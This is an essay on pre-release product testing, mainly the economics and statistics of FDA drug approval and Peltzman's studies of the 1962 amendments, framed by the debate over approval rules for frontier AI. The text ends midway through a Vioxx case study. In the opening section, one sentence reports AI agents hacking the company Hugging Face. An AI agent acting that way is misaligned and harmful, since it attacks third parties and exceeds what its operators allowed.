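# More New Products or Safer Ones: Pre-Release Testing, Innovation and Frontier AI

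## What pre-release testing is meant to do

Pre-release testing is testing that a product must undergo before the public may buy or use it. Governments require it for medicines, aircraft and other products that can injure people who could not have spotted the fault. It is meant to identify dangerous products, and often useless ones, while only a few volunteers bear the risk. Testing takes money and time, and people who would have benefited from a good product have to wait for it or never get it.

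American drug law adopted the requirement after a disaster. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company released a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for streptococcal infections that was safe as a tablet or powder. The liquid contained a lethal solvent, and more than 100 people died, many of them children, as Philipson and Sun (2007) recount in *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?* The next year Congress passed a law requiring firms to show the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before they could sell it.

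Politicians now ask whether frontier AI models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time, need something similar. They are asking because AI agents from OpenAI hacked the technology company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 and the heads of leading AI firms called for slower development in September, as WLRN reported in *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). No US federal law requires a risk evaluation before release, according to the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a December 2026 proposal by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. By then, members of Congress had put forward three plans to let a regulator block dangerous models. One of them would make approval a condition of release, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

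### Why buyers cannot judge for themselves

A buyer can judge a chair by sitting in it, but she learns very little about a blood pressure tablet by taking it. High blood pressure usually has no symptoms, so she cannot feel whether the tablet is working. If she has a stroke five years later, she cannot know whether the tablet caused it, failed to prevent it or had nothing to do with it.

Her doctor is only slightly better placed. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the tablet raises the yearly risk of a heart attack from 1 percent to 2 percent. A doctor with 50 patients on the tablet should expect one heart attack a year among them instead of one every two years, and could not distinguish that from bad luck. In a trial with 1,500 people on the tablet and 1,500 on a placebo, researchers should expect about 30 heart attacks a year against 15, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

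Danzon and Keuffel (2014), in *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry*, argue that drug regulation has an economic justification because a drug's risks and benefits are not obvious, differ between patients, and can be seen only in controlled studies of large groups. They add that the evidence is a public good, since every patient can benefit once somebody has gathered and assessed it, and that an agency with medical and statistical staff can assess it better than each doctor working alone.

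This argument supports having experts judge the evidence. It does not show that they should have the power to forbid a sale, since an agency could publish its verdict and let patients choose. The best reply is that much of the evidence would never exist if the agency could not forbid sales. An article on the economics site VoxEU notes that American firms seldom do more clinical testing than the FDA requires, which suggests that the requirement determines how much testing they do, rather than fear of lawsuits or of sceptical buyers.

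### Four ways to control the risk

Under approval regulation, nobody may sell a product until a regulator has judged the test evidence sufficient. In the United States, for example, a firm may not sell a new prescription medicine without the FDA's explicit consent. Since a 1962 law, the firm has had to prove that the drug is effective as well as safe.

Many products get an easier route because they resemble something already on the market. The seller notifies the regulator, or shows that the new product matches the old one closely enough, and so relies on the older product's record. Generic drugs are the everyday case. The maker of a generic has to show that its pill is chemically equivalent to the original and behaves equivalently in the body, but it runs no new trials of safety or efficacy. (The FDA still has to approve the generic, so similarity here replaces most of the evidence and leaves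 the approval in place.)

In other cases, the maker certifies its own product, or delegates authorised by the regulator do. Dietary supplements such as vitamin pills come close to this in the United States. Danzon and Keuffel explain that the manufacturer is responsible for a supplement's safety and needs no FDA approval to sell it, but may not make explicit health claims unless clinical trials support them. The arrangement is cheap and fast, but its obvious weakness is that the party vouching for the product also profits from it.

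Liability applies after a product has caused harm and does not require approval before sale. If the handle of a kettle snaps and boiling water scalds the owner, the owner can sue, and the prospect of paying damages gives manufacturers a reason to take care. Patients can sue over a medicine's defective design, a manufacturing fault or an inadequate warning. According to the VoxEU article, liability falls short for drugs because a firm facing huge claims can declare bankruptcy, and because many patients were already ill, which makes it hard to prove that the drug harmed them.

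In practice, countries combine these controls. In the United States, a drug needs FDA approval before it can be sold, but its maker can still be sued over it. Philipson and Sun report that judges have generally not accepted FDA approval of a warning label as a defence against the claim that the warning was inadequate.

### From laboratory to pharmacy

A company developing a new tablet for high blood pressure, for example, first tests the compound in the laboratory and in animals. Before giving it to any person, the company sends the FDA its animal and toxicity data, its manufacturing details and its plans for human trials. FDA staff have 30 days to review the package and can put the trials on hold, though they rarely do.

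The trials then run in three phases. The FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, gives their usual sizes and lengths. In Phase 1, 20 to 100 people, most of them healthy, take the drug over several months while researchers find out how much the body tolerates and what the immediate side effects are. Phase 2 tests the drug in up to several hundred patients for several months to two years. It yields more safety data and helps researchers design the next trials, but it is too small to settle whether the drug works. Phase 3 tests that in 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years. It also provides most of the safety data, because a larger and longer trial is more likely to reveal rare or slow-developing harms.

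Those are wide ranges. Zhang, Puthumana and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval*, looked at the pivotal trials, the ones on which approval chiefly rested, for drugs that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2017. The median trial treated 467 patients and measured its main outcome after 24 weeks. Twenty years earlier the medians were 277 patients and 11 weeks. (The weeks count how long researchers followed a typical patient. Recruiting everybody makes the whole trial much longer.)

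For decades the FDA would have wanted at least two such trials of the tablet, the second to confirm that the first was no fluke. In February 2026 the agency's leaders announced that one would become the default (The Independent, *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals*, 2026). For most drugs this changed little. Roughly 60 percent of first-of-a-kind drugs in the previous five years had been approved on a single study, and Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that one had been the most common number of studies behind a new approval since 2017. But many of those single-study drugs were for cancer or rare diseases, while the tablet is for high blood pressure, which is common. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre for more than 20 years, expects the new policy to matter mainly for common diseases. Steven Grossman, a regulatory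 consultant interviewed by BioSpace, thinks the agency will probably still want two trials for those diseases.

If the results are good, the company files its application, with the data from every study and a proposed label. According to the FDA's *Step 4*, reviewers then have six to ten months to decide. Specialists each check their own part of the application, and inspectors visit trial sites to look for invented or withheld data. Approval covers particular uses, which the label lists for doctors, along with who should not take the drug and what side effects to expect. The tablet can then go to pharmacies. During post-release monitoring, the company may have to run further studies, doctors and patients report suspected reactions, and the FDA can withdraw its approval.

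The upper ends of all these ranges add up to only about eight years. IQVIA's *Accelerating drug development from first in human to approval* (2026) reports a median of 10 years for the whole clinical period in 2025, up from 8.9 years in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026). IQVIA, which sells trial services to drug companies, attributes the delays to slow recruitment, long trials and the gaps between trials. The FDA's review of the application is a small part of the wait, though the agency's standards do much to determine how large the trials have to be.

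According to undated FDA figures, about 70 percent of drugs move on from Phase 1, 33 percent from Phase 2 and 25 to 30 percent from Phase 3, so only six or seven in a hundred get through all three phases. Philipson and Sun put the share at 8 percent in 2007.

### Two kinds of error

A regulator deciding on the tablet can err by approving it when its harms exceed its benefits (a false approval) or by rejecting it when its benefits exceed its harms (a false rejection).

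| | Benefits exceed harms | Harms exceed benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator allows the sale | Users gain a good product | False approval |
| Regulator keeps the product out | False rejection | Users escape a bad product |

Whether a product is safe enough to sell can depend on who would use it. In 1999 the drug company Wyeth withdrew Rotashield, a vaccine against rotavirus, from the American market because it carried a small risk of a severe bowel obstruction. Few American children were in much danger from rotavirus, so even a small risk looked too high. In poorer countries the virus killed far more children, so the balance of benefit and risk would have been very different. Yet Danzon and Keuffel note that the vaccine became unavailable there as well, and that those countries showed no interest in using it.

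With a fixed amount of evidence, a regulator can make false approvals rarer only by making false rejections more common, and vice versa. The two-trial rule is an example. By the figures in Mondaq's *FDA Announces A Single Pivotal Trial As The New Default Standard*, an inert drug has a 250 in 10,000 chance of looking effective in one trial. If it has to succeed in two independent trials, the chance falls to 0.025 × 0.025, or about 6 in 10,000, a fortyfold cut in one route to false approval. But if a trial of a drug that works has a 90 percent chance of showing it, the drug passes two trials only 81 percent of the time, so the false rejection rate rises from 10 percent to 19 percent. The company can lower that rate by enrolling more patients, which takes more money and usually more time.

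By Philipson and Sun's figures, the FDA approves 90 percent of the applications that companies submit after Phase 3, so false rejections are rarely formal refusals. Nearly all the losses come earlier, when a company drops a drug or decides against starting trials because of their cost. Many of those drugs were rightly abandoned, but nobody knows how many were not, because the trials that would have shown this never took place.

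Even when the regulator rightly approves a good product, users lose benefits if it arrives later than it could have. This loss is the cost of delay, and a simple estimate multiplies the product's yearly benefit by the length of the delay. The FDA aims to act on a standard application within 10 months and on a priority one within six, according to its *Priority Review*. If the blood pressure tablet would prevent 1,200 strokes a year (another invented number), four extra months in the slower queue would mean 400 strokes that it could have prevented. The delay should be measured against the quickest process that could still have supported a sensible decision. The whole ten years of development shouldn't count as delay, because without the trials nobody would have known the right dose, or that the tablet was one of the good ones.

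### Why a count of products is not a measure of value

Throughput is the number of new products that reach users in a given period. It is fairly easy to measure. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) counted 79 new active substances that companies launched somewhere in the world in 2025, and 53 launches in the United States. Most studies of testing rules use a count like this, but it is a poor measure of what patients care about.

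Only 30 of those 79 substances were the first of their class anywhere. The other 49 joined drugs that already worked in a similar way. Some will suit patients who could not tolerate the older drug, and some will add almost nothing. Products also differ in how many people they can help. An American "orphan" drug treats a condition that affects fewer than 200,000 people in the country, but it counts the same as a drug for millions. The official tallies can also mislead because, as Danzon and Keuffel point out, some orphan filings cover small uses of big-selling drugs that companies would probably have developed anyway.

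A count of novel drugs can also miss value because it excludes generics, which contain no new substance. In 2011, generics filled 80 percent of American prescriptions but accounted for 27 percent of drug spending.

Throughput also leaves out harm. Massengill's elixir counted as one more product in 1937, though a patient could have had the same drug as a tablet. The measure that matters is net benefit, which is total benefit minus total harm, compared with what people would use instead. Suppose a lenient regulator approves ten new drugs, of which nine prevent 100 deaths each and the tenth causes 1,000 before anyone notices. The net result is 100 extra deaths. A stricter regulator that approved only three of the good drugs would save 300 lives. If the tenth drug caused only 100 deaths, the lenient regulator would do much better than the strict one, saving 800 lives with the same throughput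 of ten.

Does stricter testing reduce the number of new products, and if so, when is the reduction worth it? Danzon and Keuffel give good reasons to expect some reduction. Trials raise the cost of each drug and delay its sale. Part of that cost is the same however few patients there are, so drugs for rare diseases become the hardest to justify. But a decline in new drugs might mean that firms had stopped launching useless ones or that they had given up on valuable ones, and we need to know which to judge whether the reduction is worth it.

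## How testing requirements change the number of new products

Testing requirements change the number of new drugs mainly by changing which compounds companies choose to develop. A company makes that choice years before anybody knows whether the compound works. A simple rule describes it. Develop the compound if

p × V × e^(−rT) > C

where p is the chance that the drug reaches the market, V is what it would be worth to the company on launch day (all its future sales, less the cost of making and selling it), T is the number of years until launch, r is the yearly return that investors demand, and C is the cost of development. The term e^(−rT) converts future money into today's money. At a return of 10 percent, a dollar that arrives in eight years is worth 45 cents now, and a dollar that arrives in ten years is worth 37 cents.

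A hypothetical drug has a 20 percent chance of success and would be worth $1,000 million at launch. If development takes eight years and costs $60 million, the expected earnings are worth about $90 million today, and the company goes ahead. If the regulator demands larger and longer trials, so that development takes ten years and costs $80 million, the expected earnings fall to about $74 million in today's value, and the company drops the drug.

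The company drops the drug only because the two changes come together, and the drug is as good as it was under the easier rules. The company would still go ahead if testing took two more years at the old cost, when it would compare $74 million with $60 million, or if testing cost more on the old timetable, when it would compare $90 million with $80 million.

The rule treats the whole cost as if the company paid it on the first day. In practice, companies pay in stages and can stop after a bad result, so they will start some projects that the rule would reject.

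### Cost, delay, uncertainty and queues

Larger trials raise C directly, and a company has to pay for its failures as well as its successes. If one candidate in five succeeds, an extra $20 million per candidate adds $100 million to the cost of each drug that reaches the market. (It adds less if some candidates fail before the expensive trials begin.)

Longer trials delay revenue. At a 10 percent return, each year of delay reduces what the launch is worth today by almost a tenth. Delay can also reduce V itself, because a patent normally runs for 20 years from filing, even if the company has nothing to sell yet. American law restores only part of the lost patent time.

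Companies also have to guess what evidence the regulator will accept. If the standard is unclear, or changes when the staff change, a company will estimate a lower chance of success, p, and its investors may demand a higher return. In the easier version of the example, the company would abandon the drug if it estimated p at less than about 13 percent.

The FDA's decisions have recently become harder for companies to predict. *Despite chaos and churn, FDA decisions hold mostly steady in H1 2026* (BioSpace, 2026) reports that by mid-2026 each of the agency's two main review centres had an acting director who was the sixth person in the job since January 2025. Andrew Tsai, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, said that the turnover had made decisions less consistent. Yet novel approvals rose from 19 in the first half of 2025 to 26 in the first half of 2026. Companies chose to develop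 those 26 products many years earlier, and any project that the turnover discourages today would have reached the market in the 2030s, so the rise doesn't show that the turnover was harmless.

Finally, a finished application has to wait for reviewers. *Regulatory Review Time and Pharmaceutical R&D* (Chorniy, Bailey and colleagues, 2020) studied drugs that the FDA approved between 1999 and 2005. Reviews took 466 days on average and ranged from 46 to 1,827 days. Doubling the review time for a disease category was associated with about six fewer drugs in development, or one fewer for every extra two and a half months of review.

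This is only a correlation. Reviews may be slow in some categories because the drugs are hard to assess, and the same difficulty could discourage companies from developing them. But waiting in a queue for review is an especially wasteful form of delay because, unlike an extra year of trials, it yields no evidence about the drug.

### Which projects and firms drop out first

Stricter requirements remove the projects that were only just worth doing. In the example, a drug with a 20 percent chance of success needs a launch value of about $670 million under the easier rules and about $1,090 million under the stricter ones. Orphan drugs are therefore among the first projects to be dropped. *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (Gieringer, 1985) describes a growing number of orphan drugs in the 1970s that were potentially useful but would have cost more to get approved than they could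 earn.

Drugs with a low chance of success are also vulnerable. For a drug with a launch value of $1,000 million, the lowest acceptable chance of success rises from 13 percent to 22 percent. This discourages the development of drugs that work in a new way more than close variants of a drug that already works, since the variants are more likely to succeed. It also discourages treatments for diseases that develop slowly, because their trials must run for years before the drug and the placebo can produce different results.

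Firms also differ, mostly in the return their investors require. Suppose the stricter rules added the two years of delay but no direct cost. A large company whose investors want 10 percent would still develop the drug. A start-up whose investors want 15 percent would value the expected earnings at $45 million, less than the $60 million cost, and would drop the project. Under the old timetable, the project would have been just worth pursuing. A large company can also spread the cost of its regulatory staff over many applications.

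Small firms have nonetheless remained a large part of the industry. Six of the seven new drugs the FDA approved in December 2025 came from biotechnology or specialty companies, and three were their makers' first American launches, according to BioCentury's *FDA approves seven NMEs in December* (2026). One month is a small sample, but these approvals are evidence against the idea that strict testing leaves drug development to large companies.

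### How testing can increase the number of products

Testing can also raise V. If doctors know that many new drugs are useless and cannot tell which, they will be slow to prescribe any of them, and the makers of good drugs lose sales. A test that doctors trust removes that suspicion. In the example, a 9 percent increase in the launch value would be enough to make the drug worth developing again under the stricter rules.

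*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, a 1973 paper by the economist Sam Peltzman, gives two reasons why drug companies might not buy such a test privately. If an independent laboratory sold its verdicts to doctors, it would struggle to stop other doctors from using them without paying. If it sold them to drug companies, doctors would suspect that the companies had paid for a favorable verdict. A public regulator avoids both problems. Peltzman reasoned that if the extra trust were worth more than the cost of compliance, a stricter law would lead to more new drugs rather than fewer.

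Testing should also discourage companies from pursuing worthless candidates. By the figures given earlier, an inert pill has about 6 chances in 10,000 of passing two independent trials. With a launch value of $1,000 million and an eight-year wait, its expected earnings are worth about $280,000, less than the cost of a single serious trial. A company that knew its pill was inert would drop it. Companies usually do not know, so the deterrent is strongest for products the maker already doubts.

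A stricter requirement reduces the number of new products if the losses from cost, delay and uncertainty are larger than the gain in trust. Theory alone does not settle whether they are. The usual test case is a law that Congress passed in 1962.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

Doctors in Europe gave the sedative thalidomide to many patients, including pregnant women. In 1961 and 1962, reports spread that women who had taken it were giving birth to babies with severe deformities. The FDA had kept the drug off the American market under the 1938 law, but some American doctors had received it for experimental use, which the law hardly regulated. The public learned from this how easily a company could give an untested drug to patients.

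Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959. Witnesses told him that companies made small changes to old drugs, patented the results and sold them at high prices with exaggerated claims. A drug company's former medical director said that the trouble with the industry's failures was that "they market so many of their failures". Peltzman doubts that Congress would have acted on these complaints without thalidomide. That disaster was about safety, and existing law had mostly kept it out of the United States, but the main innovation in the law it prompted was a test of effectiveness.

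The 1962 Kefauver-Harris amendments required a company to prove that a drug did what the company claimed, as well as that it was safe. The company could advertise only the effects it had proven to the FDA, and had to include a summary of the side effects. It also had to submit its plans for human trials to the FDA, which could change or stop the trials at any point. Before 1962, the FDA had at most 180 days to block a new drug. The amendments removed that deadline, so the company had to wait for a decision, however long it took.

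### Peltzman's estimate

American companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with a new chemical formula each year from 1951 to 1962, but 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. It is hard to know how many they would have introduced after 1962 without the 1962 law.

Peltzman built a model of the unregulated market to find out. He assumed that companies want to have a certain total number of drugs on sale, N*, which depends on how many prescriptions patients fill and how much they spend on doctors. Each year the companies launch enough new drugs to close a fixed fraction, k, of the gap between N* and the number they already have, N:

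new drugs in a year = k × (N* − N)

Peltzman fitted this model to the years from 1948 to 1962, using prescriptions and spending from about two years earlier, because a drug then took about two years to develop. He estimated k at roughly two-thirds, and the model explained 80 percent of the variation in the number of new drugs. He then entered the actual prescriptions and spending for the years after 1962. The model predicted 41 new drugs a year, about 25 more than companies introduced. Peltzman concluded that the amendments had caused the entire fall in new drugs.

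As a check, he fitted a similar model to 42 categories of drug in 1960–62, relating the number of new drugs in each category to its size and growth. That model predicted that the flow of new drugs after 1962 would be 6 percent above its 1960–62 level, but it was 57 percent below.

Critics objected that the decline had started before the law. The number of new drugs fell from a peak of 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed, so the law cannot have caused that part of the fall. Peltzman replied that the industry had always gone through cycles. His model accounts for almost all of the drop from 63 to 27 and predicts a recovery to more than 40 a year for most of the 1960s. The four-year averages partly support him. They rose from 39 new drugs a year in 1951–54 to 42 in 1955–58 and 43.5 in 1959–62, which suggests the industry was not already in decline.

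But his forecast of a recovery rests on 15 years of data and a model that includes nothing about science. If good ideas for drugs were running out, or companies had become more cautious after thalidomide, any resulting drop in new drugs would appear in the model as an effect of the law. A more cautious comparison, which starts from the low point of 27 and ignores the predicted recovery, still shows that the flow of new drugs fell by about 40 percent.

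### The comparison with Britain

New drugs also became scarcer in other countries. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, argued that this pointed to a worldwide shortage of research opportunities, because companies had already found the easier drugs and the remaining diseases were the ones scientists understood least.

In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), the economists Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the United States with Britain to separate that explanation from the effect of the law. British companies drew on the same science as American ones, and British doctors had similar training. Thalidomide had injured British children, so any fear it caused should have been at least as strong there. But Britain responded with a milder law. From 1963 it reviewed the safety of drugs before sale, as the United States had done since 1938, and it did not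 require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971.

Grabowski and colleagues counted the new drugs that each country's laboratories discovered and introduced at home, then divided that count by the industry's research spending about five years earlier. The table inverts their figures to show research spending per new drug, in millions of 1963 dollars.

| | 1960–61 | 1962–66 | 1966–70 | 1970–74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
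| United States | 4.3 | 18.5 | 25.6 | 34.5 |
| Britain | 2.5 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 16.4 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the cost of a new drug rose about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the American cost would also have risen about threefold without the amendments, then the amendments roughly doubled it.

A more careful version of the estimate gives a similar result. In Britain, the number of new drugs per unit of research spending fell by about 15 percent a year in the 1960s. Grabowski and colleagues assumed that the American figure would have fallen at the same rate without the amendments, and estimated that the amendments multiplied the cost of a new drug by 2.3. They also measured the FDA's strictness by its approval time, which rose from 7 months before the amendments to 27 months by 1967. Across all their versions, the multiplier was between 1.8 and 2.3. By these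 estimates, the amendments account for more than a third of the total rise in cost, and much of the rest had other causes.

The main bias in this method probably leads it to understate the law's harm. British companies wanted to sell their drugs in the United States, so the American requirements also raised their costs, and the method attributes that increase to causes other than regulation. The method also ignores any effect of Britain's own safety reviews. But the British figures begin in 1960, so the comparison depends heavily on only two years of data from before the law.

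Events after 1971 support the paper's interpretation. When Britain began to require proof of effectiveness, its cost per new drug more than doubled, from $6.9 million to $16.4 million, while the American cost rose by about a third. American companies were also moving more of their research abroad in those years, which the paper mentions as another possible influence.

Economists have found it difficult to measure the shortage of research opportunities directly. Martin Baily tried in 1972, using the number of drugs introduced in earlier years as a sign of how many good ideas companies had already used up. His measure seemed to work on data up to 1969, but it no longer predicted anything when Grabowski and colleagues added five more years. There may still have been a shortage, since new drugs also became more expensive in Britain, but nobody could reliably estimate how much of the increase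 a shortage explained.

The details of the American decline fit the development rule fairly well. Peltzman estimated research costs himself by extending the trend from before 1960, and also found that the amendments had doubled the cost per drug. He put the added delay at two years or more. The success rate fell too, from about one in three compounds tested in people in the 1950s to fewer than one in ten by the 1970s, according to figures from Grabowski and colleagues. Companies also turned to bigger markets, as the rule predicts. The average category in which they launched an important new drug accounted for 1.8 percent of all prescriptions before the law and 3.5 percent afterwards.

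If the amendments had made doctors trust new drugs more, each new drug should have sold better or at a higher price. But Peltzman found that new drugs' share of the prescriptions in their categories a year after launch fell from 10.7 percent in 1960–62 to 6.4 percent in 1964–69, and that their prices fell slightly relative to those of older drugs. This is weak evidence that the amendments didn't increase trust, because thalidomide had frightened doctors at the same time, and sales might have fallen further without the law.

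### Were the lost drugs any good?

The FDA at first argued, roughly, that losing 25 new drugs a year would matter little if most of them did not work. Schmidt said in 1974 that the number of truly important new drugs had been fairly steady for 22 years. Grabowski and colleagues replied that experts did not agree on which drugs were important, and that most academic lists and at least one of the FDA's own earlier rankings showed a decline.

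Peltzman answered by looking at what doctors prescribed. If companies had been using exaggerated claims to sell useless drugs, doctors should have noticed within a few years and prescribed them less. So he compared the market share of new drugs one year and four years after launch. Drugs launched in 1960–62 had 8.3 percent of the prescriptions in their categories after one year and the same share after four. The share of drugs launched in 1964–66, which had passed the new test, fell from 4.9 percent to 3.8 percent. He found no sign that doctors had become disillusioned with the older group.

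He then checked whether experts thought less of the new drugs. Many large hospitals had specialist committees to choose their drugs. At first, the drugs introduced in 1960–62 made up 5.6 percent of hospital sales in their categories, against 14.0 percent elsewhere. Four years after launch, the hospital share had risen to 11.8 percent, close to the 13.6 percent elsewhere, so hospitals seem to have been slow to adopt the drugs rather than sceptical of them. California and Illinois kept lists of drugs that the state would pay for when treating poor patients. California listed 43 percent of the drugs introduced in 1946–62 and 29 percent of those introduced in 1964–70. Illinois listed 31 percent and 27 percent.

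The American Medical Association's handbook of drug evaluations gave the critics more support. Reading its entries as harshly as he could, Peltzman classed 8 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 as ineffective or unproven and another 8 as no better than a cheaper alternative. Of 94 drugs from 1964–70, he put 2 in the first group and 7 in the second. The share of doubtful drugs fell from 20 percent to about 10 percent, though with samples this small the change could be chance.

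Even taken at face value, that improvement is much too small to explain the drop in new drugs. If 20 percent of the drugs were doubtful before the law and 10 percent after it, the number of sound new drugs fell from about 33 a year to about 15. The handbook did not cover every drug and may have left out the worst ones. But even if every drug it left out was useless in both periods, the number of sound ones still halved, from about 24 a year to about 12.

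The evidence from market shares is less convincing, because it assumes that four years of prescribing will show a doctor whether a drug works. That is reasonable for a painkiller but not for the blood pressure tablet, whose effect no single doctor can see. Gieringer points out that worthless and even harmful patent medicines often sold extremely well. Doctors did learn something, since the 16 doubtful drugs from before the amendments lost about 13 percent of their market share each year. But a useless drug for a disease without noticeable symptoms could have kept its sales indefinitely, and Peltzman's method would have counted it as a success.

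His main analysis also leaves out most of the products that disappeared. Before the amendments, companies introduced nearly 300 new products a year besides the drugs with new formulas. Most were combinations of existing drugs, and the rest were copies under new brand names. After the amendments, the number fell to 94 a year. In its handbook, the medical association strongly criticized combinations, generally because only one of the ingredients helped with a given symptom. If the amendments screened out many worthless products, those products were most likely in this group.

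Peltzman also estimated the losses in dollars, based on how much more than the price people were willing to pay for new drugs. He estimated that patients lost $300–400 million a year because of the missing drugs and another $50 million because older drugs faced less competition. On the harshest reading of the handbook, the amendments saved patients $100–150 million a year on ineffective drugs, but he cut that by more than half because doctors abandon such drugs over time. The net effect was like a 5 to 10 percent tax on the $5 billion that Americans spent on prescriptions in 1970. These figures assume that buyers know what a drug is worth, and they leave out safety, the public's main worry in 1962. In a separate study of safety, Peltzman concluded that including unusually harmful and unusually beneficial drugs made the balance worse.

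His claim that the law caused the whole decline is too strong. Costs also rose steeply in Britain, which had a milder law, and thalidomide would have made American companies more careful whatever Congress did. Stanley Lebergott, an economist who testified to the Senate in 1973, said that the number of adventurous new drugs would have fallen even if the FDA had done nothing.

Even allowing for the criticisms of Peltzman, the effect is large. The British comparison suggests that the cost per drug doubled, which would halve the number of drugs that a given research budget can produce. Gieringer, who criticizes the FDA but accepts much of the case against Peltzman, cites a study by Steven Wiggins that used only data from the 1970s and found that regulation had reduced the number of new drugs by 60 percent. (Casey Mulligan's later estimates and the reclassification of medical devices are also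 relevant.) Many of the lost drugs would probably have been useful. The amendments seem to have mostly limited the number of new drugs, and done only a little to filter out the bad ones.

### The number of new drugs today

The FDA approved 46 new drugs in 2025, according to its *Novel Drug Approvals for 2025*. It approved 50 in 2024 and 55 in 2023, and has averaged 38 a year since 2007. The 2025 total is 58 if it includes approvals by the agency's other review centre, which handles vaccines and gene therapies. The FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* already listed 46 drugs by 9 October.

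These numbers are slightly higher than the 41.5 a year of the 1950s, even though companies still have to prove that their drugs work. The counts are not quite comparable, since today's include antibodies and other biological drugs. The requirement may still be reducing the number of new drugs, because its effect could be offset by a market that is vastly larger than it was in 1970. A larger market raises V for almost every project. Measuring the effect would require knowing how many drugs companies would develop today under easier rules, which a yearly count doesn't show.

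The mix of drugs has changed too. Half of the 46 drugs approved in 2025 were orphan drugs, which strict testing should discourage most because their markets are small. Since 1983 Congress has made small markets less of an obstacle by offering companies that develop these drugs tax credits for part of the cost of testing, which lower C, and a period of exclusive sales, which raises V.

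## How much danger testing can find before release

Stricter testing deprives patients of some useful drugs, but it gives researchers a better chance of spotting a dangerous drug before it goes on sale. That chance rises quickly with the first few thousand volunteers and slowly after that, because fairly small trials reveal the common harms, and the rare ones that remain take enormous trials to find.

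### The rule of three

Suppose a drug harms a fraction p of the people who take it. Each volunteer has a 1 − p chance of escaping, so the chance that all n volunteers in a trial escape is

(1 − p)^n

If nobody comes to harm, researchers can ask how large p could be before that result would be a surprise. By convention, a surprise is something with less than a 5 percent chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

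p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if none of n users is harmed, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate of harm is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to fellow surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out only a death rate above about 3 percent.

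The actual risk may be far below the upper limit, or even zero, so the limit is not an estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who treat the limit as the risk, to be cautious, can make worse decisions. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, official guidance tells drug companies to apply the rule to side effects that appeared only after launch, which can make those effects look more common than they are.

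### A harm that strikes 1 user in 10,000

If a drug harms 1 user in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has a 74 percent chance of showing no cases (0.9999 to the power of 3,000). A trial of 6,000 still has a 55 percent chance of showing none. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case, the company needs about 30,000 people, ten times the usual maximum for Phase 3. If it sells the drug without knowing about the harm, and ten million people take it, about 1,000 of them will be harmed.

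| People taking the drug in the trial | Chance of missing a 1-in-10,000 harm | Upper limit if the trial shows no cases | Users harmed at that limit, out of ten million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 74% | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 6,000 | 55% | 1 in 2,000 | 5,000 |
| 12,000 | 30% | 1 in 4,000 | 2,500 |
| 30,000 | 5% | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 60,000 | 0.2% | 1 in 20,000 | 500 |

The last column shows diminishing returns. Adding 3,000 people to a trial of 3,000 lowers the worst plausible toll by 5,000, while adding the same number to a trial of 30,000 lowers it by about 90, at roughly the same cost.

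One case of harm is rarely enough to act on. *Safety and Effectiveness of Motherwort Injection for Hemostasis and Menstrual Regulation* describes a study of a herbal injection that had caused reactions in 0.079 percent of earlier patients. By the rule of three, enrolling about 3,800 people would give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one reaction. The researchers chose to enrol 20,000, which should yield about 16 reactions, because they wanted to know how often reactions happen and who is at risk.

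A trial needs far more patients to detect a harm that also occurs in people who don't take the drug. Suppose 1 patient in 1,000 has a heart attack each year without the drug, and the drug doubles that rate. Among 3,000 patients taking the drug for a year, researchers should expect six heart attacks instead of three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the doubling, they would need to follow about 23,500 people on the drug, and as many on a placebo, for a year.

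### Vioxx

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in May 1999. It was meant to give the same relief as older anti-inflammatory painkillers, such as naproxen, with less damage to the stomach. *FDA Drug Review Reforms* (Chorniy, Blair and Bailey, 2020), a brief that argues for faster approvals and more monitoring, says that Merck's studies before launch did little to examine the drug's effects on the heart, although some researchers were already worried about them.

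The first strong warning came from VIGOR, a trial Merck ran to compare Vioxx with naproxen in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Patients on Vioxx had about half as many serious stomach problems, as *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports, but five times as many heart attacks, according to *Review of the cardiovascular safety of COXIBs compared to NSAIDS*. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them, as aspirin does. The trial's investigators favoured the second explanation. But if Vioxx had no effect on the heart, naproxen must have been preventing four in every five heart attacks, an astonishing effect for a common painkiller.

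The results appeared in late 2000. In February 2001 the FDA prepared two reports on possible heart problems, but it required only new precautions on the label, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. Scientists urged the agency to demand more safety trials, but it did not.

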